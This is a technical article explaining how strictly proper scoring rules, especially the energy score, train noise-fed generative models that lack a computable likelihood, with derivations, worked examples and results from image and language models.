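# Training generative models with proper scoring rules when the likelihood cannot be computed

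## Scoring rules, generators and missing likelihoods

A generative model represents a probability distribution, which researchers fit to examples such as photographs, recordings or past weather and then use to draw new samples. The standard fitting method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to give the observed examples the highest possible probability. This requires a model that can compute the probability of any example, and many models that produce good samples cannot. Strictly proper scoring rules offer another way to fit them. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a predicted distribution and an observed outcome into a number, and such rules have origins in the grading of weather forecasts. A rule is strictly proper if the average score is best only when the predicted distribution is the true one. Some of these rules need nothing from the model except samples.

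### A generator without a likelihood

The models in question have a simple form. A neural network $G$ with parameters $\theta$ takes a vector of random noise $z$, drawn from some easy distribution such as a Gaussian, together with any context $c$, and returns an output

$$x = G_\theta(z, c).$$

For a fixed context $c$, the generator produces a different output for each new draw of noise. These outputs follow a distribution $p(\cdot \mid c)$, which training should bring as close as possible to the data distribution $q(\cdot \mid c)$.

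*DISCO Nets* (Bouchacourt, Kumar and Nowozin, 2016) uses such a network to estimate the pose of a hand from a depth image. Part of the hand is often hidden, so several poses fit the same image. The network runs the image through convolutional layers, appends the noise vector to the result, and passes both through further layers that output the positions of 14 joints. Each noise vector gives one candidate pose. A regression network trained on squared error would instead give a single pose near the average of the plausible ones, which can easily be a pose that no hand takes.

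Statisticians call a model of this kind implicit. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, contrast it with a prescribed model, which has an explicit formula for the log-likelihood. An implicit model specifies only a procedure for producing data, as a climate simulator does. The noise $z$ is a latent variable, a quantity inside the model that never appears in the data.

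To see where the likelihood goes missing, take one noise number, one output and the function $G(z) = z^2$, with $z$ from a standard normal distribution. The noise values 2 and −2 both lead to the output 4. The density at 4 is therefore the normal density at each of those values, divided by the slope of $G$ there (which is 4 in size) and added up, about 0.027. In general

$$p(x \mid c) = \int \delta\big(x - G_\theta(z, c)\big)\, \rho(z)\, dz,$$

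where $\rho$ is the density of the noise and the delta function picks out the noise values that land exactly on $x$. The small example worked because anyone can solve $z^2 = 4$. For a deep network one would have to find every noise vector that leads to $x$, and nobody has a practical way to do that. There is an exception for invertible networks with as many noise values as outputs, where exactly one noise vector leads to each $x$ and a standard change-of-variables formula applies, but that restricts the architecture a good deal.

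Sampling does not give the likelihood either. If the outputs are continuous, a million samples will almost surely contain no exact copy of $x$. Kernel density estimation uses nearby samples instead, but Bouchacourt and colleagues point out that it fails when the output has many dimensions.

When the noise has fewer dimensions than the output, a generator built from the usual network layers has no ordinary density. For example, $G(z) = (z, z^2)$ maps one noise number to a point in the plane. Every sample lies on a parabola, which has no area, so no density over the plane can describe the samples. A real data point will nearly always lie off the curve, where the log-likelihood is minus infinity. A small change of the parameters usually leaves it at minus infinity, so there is no gradient to follow. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan write down a density for this case as well and call it intractable,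 which understates the problem.

One repair is to add a little Gaussian noise to every output, which thickens the curve into a band. The variational autoencoder does this. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an observation into a short vector, and a decoder that rebuilds the observation from it. In the variational version the decoder also serves as a generator fed with random latent vectors. A density now exists, but the integral over $z$ is still there, so training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood instead of the likelihood itself. (Plain autoencoders matter here for another reason. Many of the systems trained with scoring rules generate the short vectors and leave it to the decoder to turn them into images or signals.)

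According to *Gradient Estimators for Implicit Models* (2017), implicit models are very flexible, but many learning algorithms, including maximum likelihood, need to evaluate the model's density.

### Why language models escape the problem

A language model is usually autoregressive, meaning it produces a sequence one element at a time, each from a distribution that depends on the elements before it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. At each step the network outputs one number for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. With 50,000 entries, this gives 50,000 probabilities that add up to one, and the likelihood of the entry that came next is one of them.

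Real-valued vectors cannot be listed this way, so the sum in the softmax would become an integral over the whole space. Shao, Meng and Zhou (2025) met this problem in *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization*, which generates images as sequences of vectors. Rounding each vector to the nearest entry in a finite codebook brings the softmax back but loses detail. Assuming that each vector follows a mixture of Gaussians limits the shapes the distribution can take, and running a diffusion model for each vector needs many denoising steps. Shao and colleagues instead replaced the softmax with a small network that takes the Transformer's hidden state and random noise and returns the next vector. This network is an implicit generator, so they needed a training objective that does not require the likelihood.

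### What a scoring rule is

A scoring rule is a function $S(p, y)$ that gives a number to a predicted distribution $p$ when the outcome $y$ occurs. If outcomes really come from a distribution $q$, the expected score is

$$S(p, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[S(p, y)].$$

The rule is proper if $S(q, q) \ge S(p, q)$ for all $p$ and $q$ in the class of distributions under consideration, so that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if equality holds only for $p = q$. Strictness matters for training because, as Shao and colleagues note, a rule that gives every forecast the same score is proper but useless as a training signal.

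The sign of a scoring rule is a matter of convention. The score here is a reward, as in Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, so higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most of the more recent literature treats the score as a penalty. Formulas from papers that use a penalty therefore need a change of sign.

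The best-known strictly proper rule is the log score, $S(p, y) = \log p(y)$. If we drop the logarithm and reward the forecaster with the probability $p(y)$ itself, the rule is no longer proper. A forecast with two outcomes is enough to show this.

Suppose rain falls on 3 days in 10, and a forecaster who cannot tell the days apart must state the same probability of rain, $r$, for every day. The raw-probability reward is $r$ on a rainy day and $1 - r$ on a dry day, so the expected reward is $0.3r + 0.7(1 - r) = 0.7 - 0.4r$. The forecaster therefore does best by stating $r = 0$, which puts all the probability on dry weather. The table compares this reward with the log score (natural logarithms) and the quadratic score, which is minus the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the other).

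| Stated probability of rain | Expected raw probability | Expected log score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.70** | −∞ | −0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | −0.765 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.639 | −0.44 |
| 0.3 (true) | 0.58 | **−0.611** | **−0.42** |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.50 |

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) introduced the quadratic score as a penalty and calculated the rain figures of 0.42 and 0.44 for constant forecasts of 0.3 and 0.2.

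The same failure occurs with continuous outcomes. If the truth is a standard normal distribution and the score is the raw density, the honest forecast has an expected score of about 0.28. Gneiting and Raftery show that a uniform forecast on a narrow interval around zero scores higher if the interval extends less than about 0.83 to each side. As the interval shrinks, its expected score approaches 0.40. A generator trained on such a reward would concentrate its samples on the most common outputs. Gneiting and Raftery also cite a 1979 result by José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, a proper rule that depends on the density only through its value at the observed point must be the log score, up to scaling and a term that doesn't involve the forecast. So a rule for models without a density has to use some other feature of the distribution.

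### From score to loss to divergence

Turning a scoring rule into a training loss takes one step, a change of sign:

$$L(p, y) = -S(p, y).$$

For the log score, the loss is $-\log p(y)$, the cross-entropy loss used to train standard language models. Minimising its average over the data is maximum likelihood estimation.

With any proper rule, the shortfall from the best achievable expected score,

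$$d(p, q) = S(q, q) - S(p, q),$$

is never negative, and if the rule is strictly proper it is zero only when $p = q$. That makes it a divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the data. For the log score it works out as

$$d(p, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\,[\log q(y) - \log p(y)],$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the quadratic score it is the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities. In the rain example, a forecast of 0.2 costs $0.44 - 0.42 = 0.02$, which is indeed $0.1^2 + 0.1^2$.

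We can't compute $d(p, q)$ directly because $q$ is unknown. But $S(q, q)$ doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so minimising the average loss also minimises the divergence, and we can estimate the average loss from observations without knowing $q$. The lowest possible average loss is $S(q, q)$, which is generally not zero. Even a perfect forecaster in the rain example has an average cross-entropy of 0.611, so you can't tell from a model's loss alone how much of it is avoidable.

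The argument also applies to models with a context, even though a training set often contains just one outcome for each context. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a rule is strictly proper exactly when only the correct conditional distribution, at almost every context, achieves the best average score over pairs of context and outcome. The hand-pose network can thus learn a distribution over poses from images that each come with a single recorded pose, given enough data and a network that generalizes from each image to similar ones.

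The guarantee has two limits. It applies to the optimum and doesn't ensure that gradient descent gets there; Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan note that the optimisation is not convex and that convergence is not guaranteed. It also assumes that the model can represent $q$. When it can't, different strictly proper rules lead to different compromises. Bouchacourt and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting a single two-dimensional Gaussian to data from a mixture of two, using one loss that gave heavy weight to errors in the first coordinate and another that gave heavy weight to errors in the second. The two fitted Gaussians differed, and each did better on the loss used to fit it. The choice of rule therefore matters for real data, which no network represents perfectly.

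An implicit generator needs a strictly proper scoring rule that consists of expectations over the model's own samples. Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021) explain in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* that replacing these expectations with means over a few draws from the generator gives an unbiased gradient estimate, which is enough for stochastic gradient descent. The energy score is such a rule, since it uses only distances between pairs of samples and between samples and the observed outcome, but the log score is not.

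### Two words with double meanings

In the literature on diffusion models, "score" instead means the gradient $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, a vector that points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The "score network" in *Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) outputs this vector. (The paper's method is called DISCO but is unrelated to DISCO Nets.) The Hyvärinen score connects the two senses. It is a strictly proper scoring rule whose divergence is the average squared difference between the model's gradient and the data's, so score matching is training with this scoring rule. The rule contains derivatives of $\log p$, so it cannot be used directly to train a generator that has no $\log p$ to differentiate.

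The term "energy" is more confusing, because energy-based models and the energy loss are different things. An energy-based model is a network $E(x)$ that defines a density proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, with a normalising constant that is usually impractical to compute. It is easy to compare the probabilities of two given points under the model, but drawing a sample usually takes an iterative procedure. An implicit generator is nearly the reverse, since it is easy to sample from but gives no probabilities. The energy loss is the training loss derived from the energy score, and it involves no such function $E$. It is named after an analogy between distances among samples and potential energy in physics.

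Some papers blur the distinction between energy-based models and generators trained with the energy score. *Energy-based Autoregressive Generation for Neural Population Dynamics* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a noise-fed generator with the energy score and presents this as bringing energy-based models to the modelling of recorded brain activity. The design is sensible, but it isn't an energy-based model by the paper's own definition, which is the usual one.

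### From weather forecasts to generators

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, meant his quadratic score to stop forecasters from raising their marks by "playing the system" instead of stating what they believed. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, and in 1956 John McCarthy characterised the proper rules for finitely many outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, extended McCarthy's result to densities. Gneiting and Raftery then gave the theory its general form and introduced the energy score as a forecasting score in the 2005 report, later published as Gneiting and Raftery (2007). Their paper already recommended strictly proper rules for fitting models as well as for judging forecasts. Implicit neural generators became popular in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, which avoid the need for a likelihood by training a second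 network to tell real data from generated data. In 2015 two groups trained generators without a second network by minimising maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between samples. This is the divergence of a kernel score, a family that includes the energy score. DISCO Nets made the link to strictly proper scoring rules explicit in 2016, using the energy score as its training objective. According to Shao and colleagues, others have since used the energy score to generate images and speech and to forecast time series.

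## Choosing a scoring rule that can be trained from samples

Some strictly proper scoring rules need only samples from the model to be computed or estimated without bias, while others need its density or derivatives of its log density.

### What each rule requires

The log score, $\log p(y)$, requires a normalised density at the observed point. Models of continuous data usually provide one by restricting the shape of the distribution. Shao and colleagues give the example of GIVT (Generative Infinite-Vocabulary Transformers, 2023), perhaps the first image Transformer to generate sequences of real-valued vectors directly. At each step, GIVT outputs the parameters of a Gaussian mixture, whose density is a short sum that is easy to compute. An invertible network first transforms the image vectors so that a mixture fits them more easily. GIVT also assumes that the coordinates of each vector are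 independent, which limits the distributions it can represent.

The most restricted case is a single Gaussian with the same fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Its log density is $-|y-\mu|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, so maximum likelihood becomes least-squares regression and the network learns only the mean $\mu$. Shao and colleagues trained a Transformer this way and tried a range of values of $\sigma$ when generating images. Even with a good choice of $\sigma$, the images were far worse than those of EAR (Energy-based AutoRegression), the image model they trained with the energy score in the same paper.

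The Hyvärinen score needs only derivatives of the log density. To see where it comes from, take one dimension and write $s_p = (\log p)'$. A natural measure of misfit is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_q[(s_p - s_q)^2]$, but it contains the unknown $s_q = q'/q$. Integration by parts removes it:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[s_p s_q] = \int s_p(x)\, q'(x)\, dx = -\int s_p'(x)\, q(x)\, dx,$$

provided that $s_p q$ vanishes at both ends of the range. What remains, apart from a term without the model, is $\mathbb{E}_q[\tfrac12 s_p^2 + s_p']$, which we can average over data. In several dimensions, and with higher as better, the score is

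$$S(p, y) = -\tfrac12\,|\nabla \log p(y)|^2 - \Delta \log p(y),$$

where $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives. A normalising constant only adds a constant to $\log p$, so it disappears on differentiation. Energy-based models can therefore train with this score.

Score matching can give the wrong answer when the boundary condition fails. Suppose the data are waiting times with density $e^{-x}$ for $x \ge 0$, and the model is $\lambda e^{-\lambda x}$. The gradient of the model's log density is $-\lambda$ everywhere and its second derivative is zero, so the average loss is $\lambda^2/2$. Minimising this pushes $\lambda$ towards 0, although the true value is 1. Restoring the discarded boundary term, $-\lambda$, gives $\lambda^2/2 - \lambda$, which is lowest at 1. According to *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula, 2026), the usual repair is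 to weight the misfit by a function that vanishes at the boundary. For non-negative data the weight $x^2$ works, and here it gives the loss $\lambda^2 - 2\lambda$, again lowest at 1. Shetty and colleagues construct a broad family of such weights and prove that the resulting scores are strictly proper for densities that satisfy the boundary conditions.

Second derivatives take a lot of computation for a large network. Diffusion models avoid them by adding Gaussian noise to the data. If $\tilde y = y + \sigma\varepsilon$, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data at $\tilde y$ equals the average of $-\varepsilon/\sigma$ given $\tilde y$. A network that predicts the added noise by least squares therefore also learns the gradient. Shao and colleagues use this to treat the diffusion loss for autoregressive image models as the Hyvärinen score estimated at several noise levels. The trained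 network supplies a gradient field, and following it takes many denoising steps.

Kernel scores and the energy score need only samples, so any generator can use them.

| Rule | $S(p,y)$, higher is better | What the model must supply | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $\log p(y)$ | A normalised density at $y$ | Softmax language models, GIVT |
| Hyvärinen | $-\tfrac12\lVert\nabla\log p(y)\rVert^2 - \Delta\log p(y)$ | Derivatives of $\log p$, with no normalising constant | Energy-based models, diffusion losses |
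| Kernel | $2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,y) - \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')$ | Samples | Moment matching networks |
| Energy | $\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert^\alpha - 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert^\alpha$ | Samples | DISCO Nets, EAR |

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $p$, and $k$ is a similarity function.

Some familiar distances between distributions are missing from the table because no scoring rule produces them. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Waghmare and Ziegel add that among the f-divergences, the family used to train many adversarial networks, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from a proper scoring rule. Adversarial training with the other divergences needs a second network, and its gradients are biased.

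### Deriving the energy score

Minus the average distance from a generator's samples to the observed outcome is not a strictly proper score. Suppose the outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs $-a$ or $a$ with equal probability. The average distance $\mathbb{E}|X - Y|$ is 1 for every $a$ from 0 to 1, so a generator that always outputs 0 scores as well as one that matches the true distribution.

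The missing ingredient is the distance between the model's own samples, $\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$, which equals $a$ here. The energy score adds it to the fit term, with twice the weight on the fit:

$$S(p, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - X'|^\alpha - 2\,\mathbb{E}|X - y|^\alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the expected score in the example is $a - 2$ up to $a = 1$ and $-a$ beyond it, so it peaks at $a = 1$, the true distribution. The factor of 2 is necessary because with equal weights the expected score would be $a - 1$ up to $a = 1$ and exactly 0 for every larger $a$. The generator could then scatter its samples arbitrarily far apart without lowering its score.

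Many papers negate and halve this rule to get a loss to minimise. *ESP* (2026), which trains a robot controller to generate an action in one step, minimises $\mathbb{E}|X-y|^\beta - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|^\beta$, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. This equals $-\tfrac12 S(p,y)$, so minimising it has the same optimum as maximising $S$.

To find the divergence, average the score over outcomes $Y$ from the data distribution $q$, with $Y'$ a second independent draw:

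$$S(p,q) = \mathbb{E}|X-X'|^\alpha - 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|^\alpha, \qquad S(q,q) = -\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|^\alpha .$$

The shortfall $S(q,q) - S(p,q)$ is therefore

$$D_\alpha(p,q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|^\alpha - \mathbb{E}|X-X'|^\alpha - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|^\alpha,$$

which statisticians call the energy distance. It compares distances across the two distributions with distances within each of them. With a context, the same calculation holds at each context separately. *Theoretical Analysis of Engression and Reverse Markov Engression* (2026) studies Engression, a method for learning conditional distributions with the energy score, and shows that the excess loss is proportional to this quantity averaged over contexts. (That paper reserves the name "energy distance" for the square root, which is a true metric.)

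### Why no other distribution scores as well

Strict propriety now amounts to the claim that $D_\alpha(p,q)$ is positive unless $p = q$. The proof rewrites a distance as a sum of waves. For $0 < \alpha < 2$ and any vector $x$ in $d$ dimensions,

$$|x|^\alpha = \frac{1}{C}\int \frac{1 - \cos(u\cdot x)}{|u|^{d+\alpha}}\, du,$$

where $C$ depends only on $d$ and $\alpha$. To check this, rotate the coordinates so that $x$ lies along the first axis and substitute $u = v/|x|$. The factor $|x|^\alpha$ comes out of the integral and leaves the constant

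$$C = \int \frac{1-\cos v_1}{|v|^{d+\alpha}}\, dv .$$

This constant is finite only for $0 < \alpha < 2$. Near zero, $1 - \cos v_1$ behaves like $v_1^2/2$, so the integral converges there only if $\alpha < 2$. Far from zero, the numerator is at most 2, and the integral converges only if $\alpha > 0$.

The next ingredient is the characteristic function, $\varphi_p(u) = \mathbb{E}[e^{iu\cdot X}]$, which determines a distribution completely. Since the draws are independent,

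$$\mathbb{E}\cos(u\cdot(X-X')) = |\varphi_p(u)|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\cos(u\cdot(X-Y)) = \mathrm{Re}\big[\varphi_p(u)\overline{\varphi_q(u)}\big].$$

Put the wave formula into each of the three terms of $D_\alpha$. The ones cancel, and the rest is a completed square:

$$D_\alpha(p,q) = \frac{1}{C}\int \frac{|\varphi_p(u) - \varphi_q(u)|^2}{|u|^{d+\alpha}}\, du .$$

The integrand is never negative, so $D_\alpha$ is never negative. If $D_\alpha = 0$, the characteristic functions agree almost everywhere. They are continuous, so they agree everywhere, and the two distributions are the same. $\square$

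The proof requires both distributions to have a finite $\alpha$-th moment, so $\mathbb{E}|X|^\alpha < \infty$ and $\mathbb{E}|Y|^\alpha < \infty$. Otherwise the three averages can be infinite, which leaves their difference undefined. A Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, fails the condition at $\alpha = 1$ but meets it at $\alpha = \tfrac12$. The generator usually meets the condition, because a continuous network fed with bounded noise has bounded outputs for a given context. In practice, the condition therefore matters mainly for the data.

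When the outcomes form a finite set, a little matrix algebra is enough. List the possible outcomes and let $\mathbf{D}$ be the table of their pairwise distances, each raised to the power $\alpha$. Then $D_\alpha = -(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q})^\top \mathbf{D}\,(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q})$, where $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ are the lists of probabilities. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) uses this form and cites a 1938 theorem of Isaac Schoenberg, by which the expression is positive for any two different lists. Take outcomes 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities ¼, ½, ¼ under the model and ½, 0, ½ under the data. Both distributions have mean 1. The formula gives

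$$D_\alpha = \frac{8 - 2^{\alpha+1}}{16},$$

which is 0.25 at $\alpha = 1$ and falls to 0 at $\alpha = 2$. Above 2 it is negative, so the wrong model would score better than the truth and the rule is not even proper.

When the outcome is a single number and $\alpha = 1$, the energy score is minus twice the CRPS (continuous ranked probability score), the standard penalty in meteorology for forecasts of a single number. The CRPS is the area under the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step function at the observed value, so it is sensitive to distance in a way that the log score isn't. For a Gaussian forecast centred at 0 with standard deviation 0.1, the log score is about −48.6 if the outcome is 1 and about −198.6 if it is 2, while the energy scores are about −1.9 and −3.9. One badly missed outcome therefore has much less influence on training under the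 energy score.

The energy score may be preferable even when a density is available. *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels* (2026) trains a network that outputs a multivariate Gaussian, for which the log score has an exact formula, but it uses the energy score for its main results. It cites criticism that the log score leads to uninformative and less calibrated predictions.

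### The energy score as a kernel score

The energy score belongs to a family with a simple recipe. Choose a symmetric similarity function $k$ and define

$$S_k(p,y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,y) - \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X').$$

Setting $k(x,x') = -|x-x'|^\alpha$ gives the energy score. Repeating the earlier calculation of the shortfall gives

$$S_k(q,q) - S_k(p,q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y'),$$

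which is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The name makes more sense once we write the kernel as an inner product of features, $k(x,x') = \langle\psi(x),\psi(x')\rangle$. The expression then equals $\lVert\mathbb{E}\,\psi(X) - \mathbb{E}\,\psi(Y)\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the average features of the model's samples and those of the data. It can't be negative, so every kernel of this type gives a proper score. Such kernels are called positive definite.

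Negative distance is not quite positive definite, since the similarity of a point to itself is 0 and all other similarities are negative. The repair is to use

$$k'(x,x') = |x|^\alpha + |x'|^\alpha - |x-x'|^\alpha,$$

which is positive definite for $0 < \alpha \le 2$. Substituting it into the recipe gives the energy score plus $2|y|^\alpha$. The extra term doesn't involve the model, so it has no effect on training.

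The score is *strictly* proper if and only if different distributions always have different average features, as Steinwart and Ziegel (2017) prove in *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces*. Machine learning researchers had already studied kernels with this property under the name "characteristic". Some common kernels lack it. The kernel $x\cdot x'$ has the point itself as its feature, so the score distinguishes distributions only by their means, and $(1 + x\cdot x')^2$ distinguishes them only by their means and second moments. A kernel that depends only on the difference $x - x'$ gives a weighted squared difference of characteristic functions, as in the proof above but with a different weight. If the weight is positive at every frequency $u$, as it is for the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, the score is strictly proper. If the weight is zero over a whole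 band of frequencies, two distributions whose characteristic functions differ only there get the same score.

Kernel scores also work for outcomes that aren't vectors. *Characteristic kernels on Hilbert spaces, Banach spaces, and on sets of measures* (Ziegel, Ginsbourger and Dümbgen, 2022) constructs characteristic kernels for spaces of functions and for sets of probability distributions.

One reason to choose distance over other strictly proper kernels is that the units of the data then don't affect which model is best, because multiplying all the data by $c$ multiplies the energy score by $c^\alpha$. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, up to a constant factor, energy scores are the only kernel scores on vectors that have this property and are also unaffected by shifts and rotations. A Gaussian kernel, $e^{-|x-x'|^2/(2h^2)}$, has a bandwidth $h$ that someone must set. If $h = 1$ and a sample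 lies 10 units from the target, the gradient pulling it closer has length about $2\times10^{-21}$, whereas the gradient of a plain distance has length 1 however far away the sample is.

Strict propriety does not determine the size of the divergence. A uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 has no probability in common with one that puts equal probability on 100 evenly spaced points in the interval, because the uniform distribution gives those points probability zero. Yet their energy distance at $\alpha = 1$ is only $1/(6\cdot100^2)$, or about 0.00002. Steinwart and Ziegel prove that bounded kernels have this weakness in general when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For any characteristic kernel, some pairs of distributions are far apart in probability but have almost zero divergence under that kernel. This insensitivity is useful for a generator whose samples all lie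 on a curve, since its energy score is finite and changes smoothly as the curve moves towards the data.

### The exponent

In theory every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 2 has the same unique optimum, but training behaves very differently across the range.

At $\alpha = 2$ the score stops being strictly proper. Let $m$ be the mean of the model's distribution and $V$ its total variance. Then $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|^2 = 2V$ and $\mathbb{E}|X-y|^2 = V + |m-y|^2$, so the loss is

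$$2\big(V + |m-y|^2\big) - 2V = 2\,|m-y|^2 .$$

The spread drops out. The loss trains the mean and leaves the rest of the distribution free, which is also what the kernel $x\cdot x'$ does, since $k'$ becomes $2\,x\cdot x'$ at $\alpha = 2$. The energy distance becomes $2|m_p - m_q|^2$, where $m_p$ and $m_q$ are the means of the two distributions. (Shao and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which changes nothing in their argument.)

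When $\alpha$ is just below 2, the energy score is still strictly proper but responds only weakly to anything except the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 2, the constant $C$ in the wave formula grows without limit because of the contribution from frequencies near zero. Those frequencies dominate the energy distance, and near $u = 0$ the characteristic functions differ mainly because the means differ.

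Setting $\alpha < 1$ causes a different problem. The gradient of $|x - x'|^\alpha$ with respect to $x$ has length $\alpha\,|x-x'|^{\alpha-1}$, which blows up as two samples approach each other because the exponent is negative. For a generator of the form $x = m + sz$, with noise $z$ and a learned scale $s$, the spread term is proportional to $s^\alpha$. Its derivative with respect to $s$ is proportional to $s^{\alpha-1}$, which tends to infinity as $s$ shrinks to zero. Generators often start with very little spread. Shao and colleagues note that independent samples are nearly identical at the beginning of training, and report that every run with $\alpha < 1$ quickly collapsed.

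Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, tested the exponent on text. Their model, CALM, compresses each chunk of tokens (short pieces of text) into one vector and predicts the next vector with a noise-fed generator trained on the energy loss. Alongside their results, the table gives the length of the gradient of a single distance for a close pair and a distant pair of points, and the energy distance between the earlier example's two distributions on 0, 1 and 2, which share a mean. BrierLM measures text quality from samples, and higher is better.

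| $\alpha$ | Gradient length, points 0.0001 apart | Gradient length, points 100 apart | Energy distance, equal means | BrierLM of CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.290 | Training failed |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | **4.70** |
| 1.25 | 0.125 | 4.0 | 0.203 | 4.42 |
| 1.5 | 0.015 | 15 | 0.146 | 4.46 |
| 1.75 | 0.0018 | 55 | 0.080 | 4.30 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The image results follow the same pattern. EAR is evaluated mainly by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. After 400 epochs of training, the smallest EAR model had an FID of 4.32 at $\alpha = 1.75$ and 188.1 at $\alpha = 2$, where it produced no meaningful images. In a separate experiment on the type of noise, also after 400 epochs, it had an FID of 3.55 at $\alpha = 1$.

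The jump between $\alpha = 1.75$ and $\alpha = 2$ fits the theory well. A loss can train a good generator even if it depends only weakly on the shape of the distribution, as long as it depends on the shape at all. The differences between 1 and 1.75 are small, and in CALM they don't follow a steady trend, so these experiments are weak evidence for fine-tuning $\alpha$. The failures below 1 come from optimisation, since $\alpha = 0.75$ has the same unique optimum as $\alpha = 1$. Both models use $\alpha = 1$ by default. At that value the gradient of each distance has length 1, so it doesn't explode for close pairs or grow with outliers.

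As $\alpha$ falls to 0, every nonzero distance raised to the power $\alpha$ tends to 1. For a finite set of outcomes, the energy score becomes the quadratic score from the rain example. For continuous outputs, it becomes the same constant for every model, so it is useless for training.

### Adding a second score

A strictly proper score can carry a second score that is only proper. Let $S_1$ be strictly proper, let $S_2$ be proper, and take a weight $0 \le w < 1$. For any $p \ne q$ (assuming that the expected scores are finite),

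$$(1-w)\,S_1(p,q) + w\,S_2(p,q) \;<\; (1-w)\,S_1(q,q) + w\,S_2(q,q).$$

The $S_1$ part is strictly smaller on the left, and its weight is positive. The $S_2$ part is no larger on the left. So the sum is strictly proper. $\square$

Combining the energy score with other proper scores gives a designer a good deal of freedom, because scores that are proper but not strictly proper are easy to make. Any score that looks at just one feature of the forecast is a candidate, including scores computed on patches of an image. The energy score guarantees that the combined score has a unique optimum.

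Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, use the lemma to train forecasts for a particular decision. Suppose a decision-maker who takes action $a$ pays the cost $c(a,y)$ when the outcome is $y$. Given a forecast $p$, the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost under $p$:

$$a^*(p) = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\,c(a, X).$$

The score $-c(a^*(p), y)$ is proper because no action has a lower expected cost under $q$ than $a^*(q)$. It is not strictly proper, since many different forecasts lead to the same action. For example, if the cost is $(a-y)^2$, the best action is the mean of the forecast, and its cost is half the energy loss at $\alpha = 2$.

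The training loss is $(1-w)$ times the energy loss (halved, with $\alpha = 1$) plus $w$ times the cost. At each step the generator draws a set of samples $x_1, \dots, x_M$. An inner optimisation finds the action $a^*$ with the lowest average cost over those samples, and the loss charges the cost of that action at the real outcome. The gradient has to pass through the choice of action. At an interior optimum the derivatives $\partial c/\partial a$ at the samples add up to zero, and differentiating this condition gives

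$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial x_m} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 c(a^*,x_m)/\partial a\,\partial x_m}{\sum_j \partial^2 c(a^*,x_j)/\partial a^2}.$$

A sample therefore receives a signal only if moving it would change how steeply the cost changes with the action. If the best action is already at the limit of what the decision-maker can do, small changes in the samples don't change it, and the decision part of the gradient is zero.

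The energy score alone has the right optimum, but no real network reaches it exactly, and the second term affects where the errors fall. Raeth and Ludwig built a synthetic task in which the outcome comes from one of two clusters and only outcomes in the cluster around 2.5 cause losses. The true average weight of that cluster is 0.4. When trained on the energy score alone, their model gave it too little weight, and the error shrank as $w$ increased. At $w = 1$, with no energy score, the model still chose the right actions but its samples took extreme values, which can happen when a score is proper but not strictly proper.

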